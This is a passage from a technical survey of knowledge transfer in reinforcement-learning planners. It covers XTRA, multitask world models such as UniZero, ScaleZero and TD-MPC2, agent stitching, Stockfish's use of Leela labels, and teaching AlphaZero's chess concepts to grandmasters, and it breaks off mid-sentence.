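A new Atari game changes the pictures, the rules and the rewards together. XTRA, the method that Xu and colleagues built on EfficientZero, prepares a network on several old games and then trains it on a new one for the usual 100,000 steps. It works in four stages:

1. *Recordings.* For each old game, the researchers saved 12 versions of EfficientZero during a training run and recorded 64 games by each. This gave about a million steps per game, many of them from weak play.
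2. *Teachers.* A separate EfficientZero network learns each old game from its recordings alone.
3. *Distillation.* One new network learns to reproduce the policies and values of all the teachers, along with the recorded rewards. Training a single network on all the games directly gave low scores in the four games tested, while the distilled network nearly matched the teachers in three of them.
4. *Fine-tuning.* The distilled network plays the new game and learns from it, while it continues to train on the recordings of the old games.

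The loss in the last stage adds the old games to the new one, each with its own weight η:

L = L_new + η₁L₁ + η₂L₂ + …

An old game's weight, η, depends on how often training on it would change the network in a similar direction to training on the new game. At each update in a test period, the program computes the change each game would make to the network's parameters and measures the cosine similarity between the old game's change and the new game's. The weight is the share of updates in which the similarity exceeds 0.1. If this happens in 60 of 100 updates, η is 0.6 until the next test period. An old game whose changes usually oppose the new game's gets a weight near zero.

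In the main experiment, the targets were five shooting games and five maze games. For each target, XTRA first trained on the other four games of the same kind. The table shows mean scores relative to EfficientZero trained from scratch:

| Version | Shooting games | Maze games | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EfficientZero with XTRA's larger network | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
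| XTRA | 1.36 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| XTRA without old data in fine-tuning | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| XTRA without pretraining | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| XTRA with equal weights for all games | 2.06 | 0.70 | 1.38 |

XTRA's mean gain over the ten games was 23%. The larger network doesn't explain the gain, because EfficientZero did worse with that network. Ordinary fine-tuning, without the old data, gained only 4%, so pretraining helped little unless training also continued on the old games.

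The mean of 2.06 for equal weights comes largely from Demon Attack, where that version scored 51,046 points and EfficientZero scored 11,523. The median for equal weights over all ten games was 1.04, compared with 1.25 for XTRA. XTRA's own scores on Demon Attack ranged from 8,051 to 27,574 points across runs, so five runs per game leave considerable uncertainty about the gain in any single game.

XTRA scored lower than EfficientZero in two of the ten games, by 18% in Amidar and 5% in Wizard of Wor. The version without old data beat EfficientZero by 11% in Amidar and 21% in Wizard of Wor. Apparently, the pretraining helped in both games, but the old recordings later lowered the scores, despite the adjustable weights.

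In another experiment, Xu and colleagues pretrained one network on eight varied games and fine-tuned it on five others. The mean human-normalised score rose from 129% to 187%, but the median rose only from 33% to 35%. Krull and Assault accounted for about 98% of the increase in the mean, and the score in Seaquest fell by 32%. Assault also resembled some of the pretraining games, since it is a shooting game and so were at least three of those eight.

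In a stricter test of transfer between dissimilar games, XTRA was pretrained on maze games and fine-tuned on shooting games. It did about as well as EfficientZero trained from scratch, so pretraining had no clear benefit. The adjustable weights probably kept pretraining from hurting performance.

In the experiment with varied games, pretraining on more games raised the mean human-normalised score, from 123% with none to 165% with two, 174% with four and 187% with eight. The amount of pretraining data grew with the number of games, so the gain may have come from variety, quantity or both. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports results from much larger pretraining in robotics. It tested DreamZero, a robot system that generates a video of a task together with the movements to carry it out. On ten tasks missing from its training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces,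 DreamZero completed 39.5% of the work on average, against 16.3% for other pretrained robot systems. DreamZero is very different from MuZero, so the result is little evidence of what a small planner could achieve.

In XTRA, keeping only the representation function helped slightly, and keeping the dynamics function as well brought most of the gain. Keeping the old policy and value outputs made no significant difference. The old policy did matter in Crafter, probably because Walker and colleagues' program stayed in the same world, where knowing how to get around remains useful, while a policy for Phoenix offers much less guidance in a different game.

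XTRA's pretraining uses far more experience than it saves in a new game. The four old games took about 4.4 million steps, including the runs that produced the recordings. A new game is limited to 100,000 steps, so even if transfer removed the need for any new play, the pretraining would have to be reused for 44 new games to save as many steps as it used. The method makes sense when recordings already exist or when steps in the old games are much easier to collect than steps in the new one.

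### Forgetting and negative transfer in learning curves

Xu and colleagues explained the poor result of ordinary fine-tuning by catastrophic forgetting. A network's first games at a new task are bad, and learning from them can change its weights so much that the useful knowledge is gone before the network has made use of it. To recognise this in practice, one needs the score on the old game as well as the new one. These invented curves show what to look for:

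| Thousands of steps in the new game | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New game, from scratch | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| New game, fine-tuned with old data | 10 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| New game, fine-tuned without old data | 10 | 8 | 20 | 38 | 50 | 60 |
| Old game, during fine-tuning without old data | 90 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New game, after unsuitable pretraining | 5 | 8 | 15 | 25 | 32 | 38 |

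Without data from the old game, the network loses its early advantage within 20,000 steps and then learns no faster than a network that started with random weights. Its score in the old game falls sharply over the same period, so forgetting is the likely cause. After unsuitable pretraining, the network starts 5 points ahead of the randomly initialised one but is behind it from 20,000 steps onwards. A zero-shot test alone would have missed this negative transfer.

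If nobody needs the old game any more, forgetting it does no harm by itself. A network can forget it completely and still learn the new game faster than a network trained from scratch. If the pretrained network later loses its lead, that doesn't prove it forgot anything, because the network trained from scratch may have caught up. This could fully explain the lost lead after 20 million frames in Walker and colleagues' test on Meta-World.

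Repeating the run with the old data included is a useful check for forgetting, but it can mislead. In XTRA's shooting games, old data raised the mean score by 11% even when the network started from random weights and had nothing to forget. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the extra training examples rather than from preserving earlier knowledge. That version's median score was 18% below EfficientZero's, however, so the benefit was very uneven.

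Freezing part of a network prevents that part from forgetting, but it can also limit later learning. When Xu and colleagues froze the representation function, XTRA still learned faster than EfficientZero at first but stopped improving too early. A learning curve that rises quickly and then levels off below the others suggests that some part of the network needs to change but can't.

Training that improves a policy's first score can make its later learning worse. Keller and colleagues trained new policies inside finished models for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates before letting them play. In a simulated walking task, longer training improved both the first score and later learning. In Craftax, longer training improved the first score up to 50,000 updates but made later learning worse. Training for 500,000 updates did considerable damage without improving the first score further. They suggest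 that the model was accurate only in familiar situations, so the policy became increasingly committed to them. Saving the policy at several points and briefly fine-tuning each version would be a more sensible way to choose one than picking the best first score.

The problem grows when tasks arrive one after another, since learning each task can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using a shallow model and always choosing the version that best fits all the experience so far. Their program plans directly with this model for whatever reward function it receives, so it has no trained policy to forget. They proved that the model's regret, here its extra error compared with the best single model in hindsight, grows only as √(log T) over T steps. In Continual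 Bench, an environment they built for such task sequences, the program kept its old skills while learning new ones and outperformed deep learned models that used various methods to reduce forgetting.

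## Training one network on many tasks at once

A team can train a network on all the tasks together instead of moving it from one task to the next. KataGo does this with different board sizes, AlphaViT with three board games, and XTRA with multiple games in its distilled model.

A network that plays 26 games may store 26 separate skills in one set of weights without learning anything the games have in common. Knowledge is shared between tasks when practice on one improves results on another. To show this, a jointly trained network must either outperform separate networks of the same size that had the same experience per task, or learn a task left out of its training faster than a network that starts from random weights.

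### Why tasks interfere

At each training step, every task's data imply a small change to the weights that would reduce that task's loss fastest. A shared network applies the sum of these changes. Two changes, g₁ and g₂, conflict when their cosine similarity is negative:

cos(g₁, g₂) = g₁ · g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖) < 0

Suppose a network has only two weights. The best change for Pong is (4, 1) and the best change for Seaquest is (−1, 1), so their cosine similarity is −0.51. Their sum is (3, 2), and its dot product with Seaquest's change is 3 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = −1, so applying the sum makes the network slightly worse at Seaquest. If Pong's change had been a quarter as large, the sum would have been (0, 1.25) and the network would have improved at Seaquest. The effect on Seaquest therefore depends on the size of the two changes as well as their direction.

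Differences in reward scale make this worse. With squared errors, a 10% error on a value of 10 adds 1 to the loss, while a 10% error on a value of 100,000 adds 100 million, so the high-scoring game would dominate almost every update. Most multitask planners avoid this by predicting categories, as MuZero does in Atari.

Interference can also damage the network itself. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained one network on eight Atari games using UniZero, a relative of MuZero. Performance improved steadily on Pong and Hero, but on Seaquest and Chopper Command it improved at first and then collapsed. During the collapse, the share of dormant units (those whose output stays close to zero) rose sharply. A unit stuck at zero may pass no learning signal to its weights, so it can stay dormant permanently.

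The researchers also measured how many independent directions a hidden layer uses, a quantity called the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

Here p_k is the k-th singular value's share of the total. Four equal shares give a rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. The rank fell along with the game scores. Pu and colleagues suggest that changes to the network from the easy games overwhelmed those from the hard ones and left it with too few distinct features. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the dormant units caused the collapse.

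### UniZero on eight games and on 26

*UniZero* (2024) replaces MuZero's dynamics function with a transformer that receives the recent hidden states and actions. In MuZero, a single hidden state has to carry all the relevant history. UniZero's tree search uses 50 simulations per move. In training, UniZero encodes every screen in a ten-step sequence, whereas MuZero encodes only the first.

For multitask training, all games share the encoder and the transformer, but each has its own output layers. Each update uses 32 samples from every game and averages the losses. These are the human-normalised scores on eight games after 400,000 environment steps, calculated from the published game scores:

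| Program | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One UniZero network for all eight | 38% | 26% |
| Eight separate UniZero networks | 32% | 17% |
| One MuZero network for all eight | 22% | 9% |

The paper gives a mean of 46% and a median of 41% for the joint UniZero network, but these don't match the values calculated from the scores it lists. The figures it gives for the other two programs do match their listed scores.

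The joint network still did better than the separate ones, but it had 12 transformer layers and they had two each. Larger joint networks learned faster in all eight games, so size alone could explain the difference. The game most likely to have benefited from shared knowledge is Alien, where joint training raised the score from 580 to 1,003. *UniZero* attributes this to Alien's resemblance to Ms. Pac-Man, another maze game. Joint training did not raise the score in Ms. Pac-Man, which went from 1,012 to 989.

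*UniZero* reports that one network trained on all 26 games of Atari 100k performs about as well as separate networks. Pu and colleagues, however, found that the joint network did clearly worse, with a mean of 31% compared with 38% for the separate networks.

### Sending games to different experts

Pu and colleagues tried several remedies on the eight games. Telling the network which game it was playing sped up early learning but did not prevent the collapse. A method for reconciling conflicting changes made each training step about 40% slower and helped only in some games. Keeping the hidden state at a fixed scale prevented the collapse but limited the final scores.

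The most effective remedy was a *mixture of experts*. In each transformer layer, it replaces one large block of weights with eight smaller networks, the experts, and a router that picks one of them for each input. A ninth expert processes everything:

output = shared expert(x) + chosen expert(x)

If Pong and Seaquest use different experts, their changes to those experts can't conflict. Pu and colleagues called the resulting program ScaleZero. They measured almost no conflict within the eight chosen experts but a lot in the shared one. Conflict in the encoder, which all games still share, was about the same as before. During training, each game came to rely on fewer experts.

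The researchers also proved limits on the conflict. Early in training, the router sends tasks to experts more or less at random. With K tasks and M experts, the chance that at least two tasks land on the same expert is:

1 − M! / ((M − K)! × M^K)

If eight games are each assigned at random to one of eight experts, the chance that at least two share an expert is 99.8%. With 26 games it is certain, so random routing does little to protect the layer as a whole. The benefit comes after the router has learned to separate the tasks. If one task uses *a* experts, another uses *b*, and they share *U*, the expected conflict is roughly proportional to *U* / (*ab*). Two games that each use two experts and share one would have a quarter of the conflict of two games that always use the same expert.

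The next table compares one ScaleZero network with separate UniZero networks. The totals for the separate networks are calculated from the published figures for one task.

| | Separate networks | One ScaleZero network |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games: mean | 38% | 39% |
| 26 Atari games: median | 21% | 16% |
| 26 Atari games: weights | 1,139 million | 366 million |
| 26 Atari games: training | 7.6 GPU-days | 48 GPU-days |
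| 18 control tasks: mean | 787 | 770 |
| 18 control tasks: median | 875 | 887 |
| 18 control tasks: weights | 470 million | 340 million |
| 18 control tasks: training | 2.3 GPU-days | 16 GPU-days |

On Atari, ScaleZero needed a third as many weights as the separate networks but about six times as much GPU time. Its scores are close to theirs, which is what shared storage would produce. Pu and colleagues attribute its slightly higher mean score to transfer between games, but a difference of one percentage point is weak evidence, especially as the median was lower. They did not test ScaleZero on any game left out of training.

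ScaleZero may also have had more experience per game. The paper gives ScaleZero's Atari budget as 400,000 steps in one place and 100,000 to 300,000 in another. The separate networks' scores nearly match the 39% and 22% that UniZero originally reached with 100,000 steps.

Matching separate UniZero networks is also a low standard, given that EfficientZero averaged 194% on the same games. Even a single network can do much better than ScaleZero. The one in *Mixture-of-World Models*, which has separate modules for compressing different kinds of images, reached 110%.

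### Adding capacity during training

Pu and colleagues also tried enlarging the network as training went on. All tasks first train the base network for 10,000 updates. The program then freezes it and adds a small set of new weights, called an adapter, in each of up to four further stages. After stage s, a weight matrix in the transformer is:

W = α₀W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + … + α_sB_sA_s

W₀ is the original weight matrix, which stays frozen, and each product BA is an adapter made from two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix, an adapter of the size used here has 98,304 weights, a sixth as many as the original. Training adjusts the newest adapter and the factors α, each between 0.8 and 1.2, that scale the older parts.

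A new stage begins when enough tasks have reached their target scores or when the current stage has used up its updates. In the run the researchers analysed in detail, every new stage began because the updates had run out, so the timing of added capacity depended on the schedule rather than on the program's progress.

On the 18 control tasks, this version matched the separate networks' performance using 71.5% of the environment steps that ordinary ScaleZero needed. The program stops collecting data for a task once that task is solved, which probably explains much of the reduction. Separate networks could also stop early, so the result doesn't show that joint training needs less experience than separate training.

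The network's behaviour on a solved task can still change even when the old weights are frozen, because the formula adds every new adapter to the matrix that all tasks use. To keep that behaviour the same, a user would have to save the earlier values of α and switch off the later adapters for that task.

### TD-MPC2 and left-out tasks

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, provide better evidence of shared knowledge, because they tested their network on tasks it had not trained on. TD-MPC2 controls simulated robots and plans with a learned model but without a tree. At each decision it draws many short sequences of actions at random and uses the model to score each one:

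score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)r_(H−1) + γ^H Q

The r terms are predicted rewards over H steps, and Q is the predicted value of what follows. The program then shifts its random draws towards the sequences that scored well and repeats the process a fixed number of times. It carries out only the first action of the resulting sequence before planning again. Some of the candidate sequences come from a learned policy, which speeds up the search.

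Every part of the network also receives a list of numbers that identifies the task, so that one network can handle many tasks. The network learns these lists along with everything else. Tasks with similar lists tended to involve the same robot or the same objects, even when their goals differed. For example, opening a door and closing it had similar lists. This suggests that the network used some of the same knowledge for both, though the similarity doesn't measure how much that helped.

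Hansen and colleagues trained networks of five sizes on 80 tasks. The score averages success rates and rewards on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Weights | GPU-days (RTX 3090) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| 5 million | 4.2 | 49.5 |
| 19 million | 5.3 | 57.1 |
| 48 million | 12 | 68.0 |
| 317 million | 33 | 70.6 |

They say performance had not levelled off at the largest size, but the last increase in size added only 2.6 points and took nearly three times the GPU time.

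These figures exclude the training needed to produce the data. The networks learned from 545 million steps recorded from 240 single-task agents, three per task. Much of what the joint network learned may be what those agents had already found. By themselves, its scores on the 80 tasks could mean only that it stores separate solutions in one set of weights, without learning on one task helping with another.

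To test learning on new tasks, the researchers trained a 19-million-weight network on 70 tasks and then fine-tuned it separately on each of ten others. After 20,000 steps, it scored about twice as high as a network trained from scratch. The gain came from knowledge shared across tasks, because the network had not been trained on any of the ten before. Five of the ten were Meta-World tasks, which use the same simulated arm as the Meta-World tasks in training, so knowledge of how the arm moves probably helped. The result covers only early learning, so it doesn't show whether the pretrained network would still score higher after longer training.

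Fine-tuning saves little experience compared with the amount used in pretraining. Even if it saved all 20,000 steps on every new task, the total saved would match the size of the 80-task dataset only after about 27,000 new tasks.

A program can use a shared model without planning at every decision. *PWM* describes a program that trains one model on recorded data, then uses it to train a separate policy for each task in less than ten minutes. On a set of 80 tasks, it earned up to 27% more reward than earlier programs, without planning as it acted. The tasks share a model but not a policy, which removes one source of interference.

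### From 80 tasks to 200

TD-MPC2's multitask networks learned only from recorded data until they were fine-tuned. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) trained a successor called Newt on 200 tasks, ranging from robot manipulation and walking to navigation and arcade games. Newt first learns from demonstrations and then practises all the tasks together, with a written instruction identifying each one. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, notes that every task has a fixed length and never ends early, so the tasks are more uniform than a real collection would be.

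Newt learned the 200 tasks with less data than the other multitask programs in the comparison, and it adapted quickly to unseen tasks. The quick adaptation is evidence that Newt shares knowledge across tasks, but its better multitask scores could also come from a better algorithm. Although Newt takes written instructions, its developers say on Hugging Face that they don't expect it to work reliably on new tasks without fine-tuning.

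Knowledge should be easier to share between tasks that all involve the same body. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) applies this idea to a simulated humanoid that has to walk, crawl, climb stairs and clear hurdles. Its legs respond to a force in the same way in every task, so each task's data can improve predictions for the others. The 26 Atari games have no such common physics. The paper's program, EZ-M, has only 16 million weights and reportedly needs less experience than much larger programs.

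Fine-tuning a network on a new task may still worsen its performance on the old ones. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) therefore uses a harder test, in which TD-MPC2 networks trained on 70 tasks must learn ten new tasks together while maintaining their performance on the original 70.

### AdA: learning to adapt within a few trials

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) went further in 2023 by adapting to new tasks without changing its weights. It trained on a vast range of computer-generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. The tasks differed in layout, goal and the rules for what happens when objects touch, and AdA often had to discover these rules by experiment.

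AdA had several trials at each task, and its transformer carried memory from one trial to the next. Training rewarded good results across the trials, so the agent did better if it explored early and used what it found later. An automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at each stage of training.

The learning rule, Muesli, is related to MuZero's. It trains a model to predict rewards, values and policies several steps ahead, which improves the network's hidden states. But the agent acts directly from its policy, without a tree search.

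With its weights fixed, AdA improved on new tasks from the same generator within a few trials, about as quickly as people did. This is the clearest case among these systems of knowledge shared across tasks, because the improvement had to come from a general way of exploring that AdA had learned from other tasks. But the new tasks used the same world, body and kinds of rules as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show that AdA could adapt equally fast to an Atari game or a real robot.

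The "few trials" count for AdA excludes its training, which took billions of environment steps. That is far more than most projects could collect without a fast simulator. Training also required a generator that could supply an enormous variety of related tasks. For a handful of tasks, training a separate network for each would use much less experience.

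## Passing knowledge between trained planners and to people

Fine-tuning and joint training keep what a planner has learned inside the network that learned it. When the recipient is a person or a system with a different design, researchers have to transfer the knowledge out of that network. They can transfer it as weights, labelled positions, concepts or a rule for learning.

### Why two networks' weights do not fit together

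The hidden units of a network have no fixed order. Suppose a tiny chess network has two hidden units, the first for White's threats and the second for Black's, with output weights of 1 and −1, so its value is White's threats minus Black's. A second network, trained from different random weights, may have the units in the opposite order, with output weights of −1 and 1. The two networks play identically. But if an engineer connects the first network's hidden layer to the second network's output, the value has the wrong sign. Averaging the weights doesn't work either, because both output weights become 0.

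The units in a layer of 256 can be ordered in 256! ways, a number with 507 digits. Two training runs may also spread the same information over different combinations of units, or learn different preferences. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) compared four AlphaZero networks trained from different random seeds. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of the networks gave a knight move a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave a pawn move a probability nearly as high. Many experts consider the two moves equally good.

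### Joining parts of separately trained agents

An agent that plays from screen images has an *encoder*, which turns the image into a hidden state, and a *controller*, which turns the hidden state into an action. Joining one agent's encoder to another's controller, known as stitching, requires translating between their hidden states.

Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, avoided the problem of coordinates by describing each hidden state x through its cosine similarity to a set of reference states, called anchors:

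z = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_d)]

If a network encodes a screen as (3, 4) and an anchor screen as (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A network with the two units swapped encodes them as (4, 3) and (3, 4), and the similarity is still 0.96. A controller trained on these similarities can therefore work with another encoder, provided both encoders use matching anchors. The researchers obtained matching screens by recolouring images or by replaying the same actions in two versions of a game.

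R3L has to be built in from the start of training. As the encoder trains, the anchors' hidden states change too. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), this makes reinforcement learning even less stable than usual. R3L uses a running average of the anchors to reduce this instability.

A later method, SAPS, works on finished agents. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, used the anchors to calculate a matrix R and a vector b that convert one agent's hidden states into another's:

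τ(x) = Rx + b

They tested both methods on CarRacing, a top-down driving game, with no further training after joining the parts. The last column shows the score of an ordinary agent trained as a whole for the same conditions.

| Encoder trained on | Controller trained on | Joined directly | R3L | SAPS | Trained as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass | Green grass, other seed | 175 | 781 | 822 | 829 |
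| Green grass | Blue grass | −4 | 794 | 829 | 829 |
| Green grass | Slow driving | 148 | 268 | 764 | 996 |
| Distant camera | Green grass | 152 | 527 | 714 | 872 |

The first row shows that a different random seed is enough to make the parts incompatible, even in the same game. Alignment removes nearly all of this incompatibility but works less well when the camera or the driving task changes.

Stitching can save a lot of training when a project needs many combinations. CarRacing had four appearances and four tasks, and training an agent for each of the 16 pairs would take 52 hours. Four agents that between them cover every appearance and every task take 13 hours, a saving of 39. (The R3L paper's text says 88 hours, which is more than the total.)

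SAPS did much worse in LunarLander, where the player lands a spacecraft. Stitched agents scored between 8 and 52 at normal gravity, compared with about 200 for agents trained as a whole. They scored below −200 with controllers trained for weaker gravity. The aligned hidden states were very similar to the originals, but that wasn't enough for good play. The researchers suggest that small errors in the hidden state push the craft off course until it crashes.

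The agents in these tests acted directly from a policy. In MuZero, the parts would be joined after the representation function, so any error there would pass through the dynamics function at every imagined step. A planner could therefore be more sensitive to poor alignment than these agents were.

Stitching also can't supply a skill that neither agent has. It can combine a familiar appearance with a familiar task, but a new task still needs a controller trained for it. The method can't be used between chess and Go, because chess positions have no corresponding Go positions to serve as anchors.

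### Labelled positions from Leela to Stockfish

A labelled position is a board with a judgement of it, such as the chance of winning or the best move. Unlike a hidden state, it has the same meaning in every chess program, so the teacher and student can have completely different designs. XTRA's distillation used the same approach for Atari games.

Stockfish now depends on such labels from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), the open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on Leela's data, which is openly licensed for anyone to reuse. For version 14, Stockfish's developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. They had over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations available to train version 18, and for version 19 they used hundreds of billions, all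 rescored by a strong Leela network.

The labels let Stockfish benefit from Leela's self-play without repeating it or adopting Leela's slower network. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish can search over 500 million positions a second, which requires a network that is very quick to evaluate.

It is unclear how much strength the labels added. Version 19 gained up to 44 Elo over version 18, but its network design and training method also changed. Version 14 had a new network design as well as the new data.

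### A chess network trained on Stockfish's judgements

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) transferred knowledge in the other direction, from Stockfish's search to a network that plays without search. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labels and took 8,864 processor-days, equivalent to about nine days on 1,000 processors.

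The largest network, a transformer with 270 million weights, learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, it evaluates every legal move once and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The researchers rated it in a tournament against other programs and tested it on 10,000 chess puzzles:

| Player | Search | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
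| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network did not simply memorise the answers. Against people on Lichess, it reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It was much stronger than AlphaZero's network without search, although it also had about ten times as many weights. But it remained 412 points below its teacher, and Leela's value network also beat it without search.

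Labelling every legal move, rather than each position once, helped mainly because it produced 29 times as many labels. In smaller tests, networks trained on all the moves solved 83% of puzzles, compared with 66% for those trained only on the best move. Most of that difference disappeared when both had the same number of labels.

The choice of label also limited what the student learned. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten. The network therefore didn't learn to choose the quicker win, and it sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or lost. The researchers had to use Stockfish to choose the move in some overwhelmingly won positions.

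### Why labels stop at the edge of the game

A label, like a value function, holds only for the rules and reward under which the teacher computed it. Labelling a new game requires a teacher that already plays it well, so labels can be an efficient way to copy a solution, but only after one has been found.

The student's knowledge is much less useful even in a close variant of chess. In Fischer random chess, also called Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, but the aim and nearly all the rules are the same. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest transformer had a rating of 2,054 against Lichess bots in standard chess and 1,539 in Fischer random.

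*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) entered another chess transformer in tournaments against five weak levels of Stockfish. The transformer came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde, where White has many pawns and no king. Even in Horde, it made legal moves and won 107 of 500 games against a version of Stockfish adapted to variants. Its knowledge of how pieces move apparently carried over to strange positions much better than its judgement of which moves were good.

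More labels can fix this when the teacher can play the variant. Stockfish's developers added Fischer random positions to the training data for version 15.1. The largest gains came in that variant, up to 50 Elo when White's and Black's pieces start in different shuffled orders.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

People can't read billions of labels, so passing a planner's knowledge to them requires something more compact. McGrath and colleagues first checked whether AlphaZero's network contained ideas that chess players already use. They took concepts that a program can calculate exactly, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and trained a simple *probe* to predict each one from the numbers z in one layer of the network:

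g(z) = w · z + b

The probe learns only w and b, while AlphaZero's weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts the concept accurately in new positions, the layer it reads contains the information in an easily readable form. The researchers used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and 30,000 to test it. They repeated the test for every layer and for many stages of training, including the untrained network as a control.

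Many concepts became much easier to read from AlphaZero's network after about 32,000 training steps, although it had never seen a human game. The relative values it gave the pieces also approached those that beginners learn. The network from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied those games before he saw the other results, and attributed the difference to the later network's better grasp of piece values.

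A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses a concept to choose moves. Probes could read imbalance, a measure of how the two sides' pieces differ, in the early layers but not in the last shared layer, and it had almost no connection with AlphaZero's value estimates. Most of the patterns McGrath and colleagues found in the later layers had no explanation in human terms.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer. Their probes recognised six strategic concepts with roughly 70% to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% by the fifteenth layer. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also fell on Chess960 positions, by 4 to 11 percentage points with their best method. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they had only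 40 Chess960 positions for each concept, and those positions may be harder to classify.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these probably involve something the program learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines from the same search. A concept is a list of numbers, v, that gives the preferred line a higher score at each step t:

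v · z_t(preferred line) > v · z_t(worse line)

The method looks for the vector v that meets these conditions and whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. Other positions that meet the same conditions become examples of the concept.

Most of the candidates were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first looked for concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples. That version had to disagree with the final network on the best move in more than 80% of a concept's positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept concepts that were described better by patterns from AlphaZero's games than by patterns from grandmasters' games, and it removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

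Training on a small set of examples improved the student's choices in new examples of the same concept. AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach the same level on those positions. Random positions from AlphaZero's games helped the student much less.

Four grandmasters who had each held a world championship title then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without a name or explanation for the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

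| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king and then retreated it to that square. The small weakness this created made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles on it before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

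Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. If the lessons had no effect, at least 8 of the 10 changes would go in the same direction about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. But the published counts imply a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report.

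The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers did make that comparison for the student network. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to expect surprising moves in general, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

In both lessons, the student learned from labelled positions. The researchers used the list of numbers that defined the concept only to choose those positions, and the list would mean nothing in another network's coordinates. Because the positions were well chosen, the learner needed very few of them, and each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. The researchers still needed a fully trained AlphaZero and many searches to find those puzzles. They tested the concepts only in chess, so we don't know whether a person could apply them to another game.

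### Passing on a way of learning

A learning rule contains no facts about any particular game, so it can apply where labels and chess concepts can't. People designed the rules for AlphaZero and MuZero, choosing what the networks should predict (policies, values and, in MuZero, rewards) and how each error should change the weights. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind let a program discover these details.

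Their method, DiscoRL, uses *meta-learning*, in which one learning process improves another. In simplified form, an agent with weights θ updates them by a rule, L, whose own adjustable numbers are φ:

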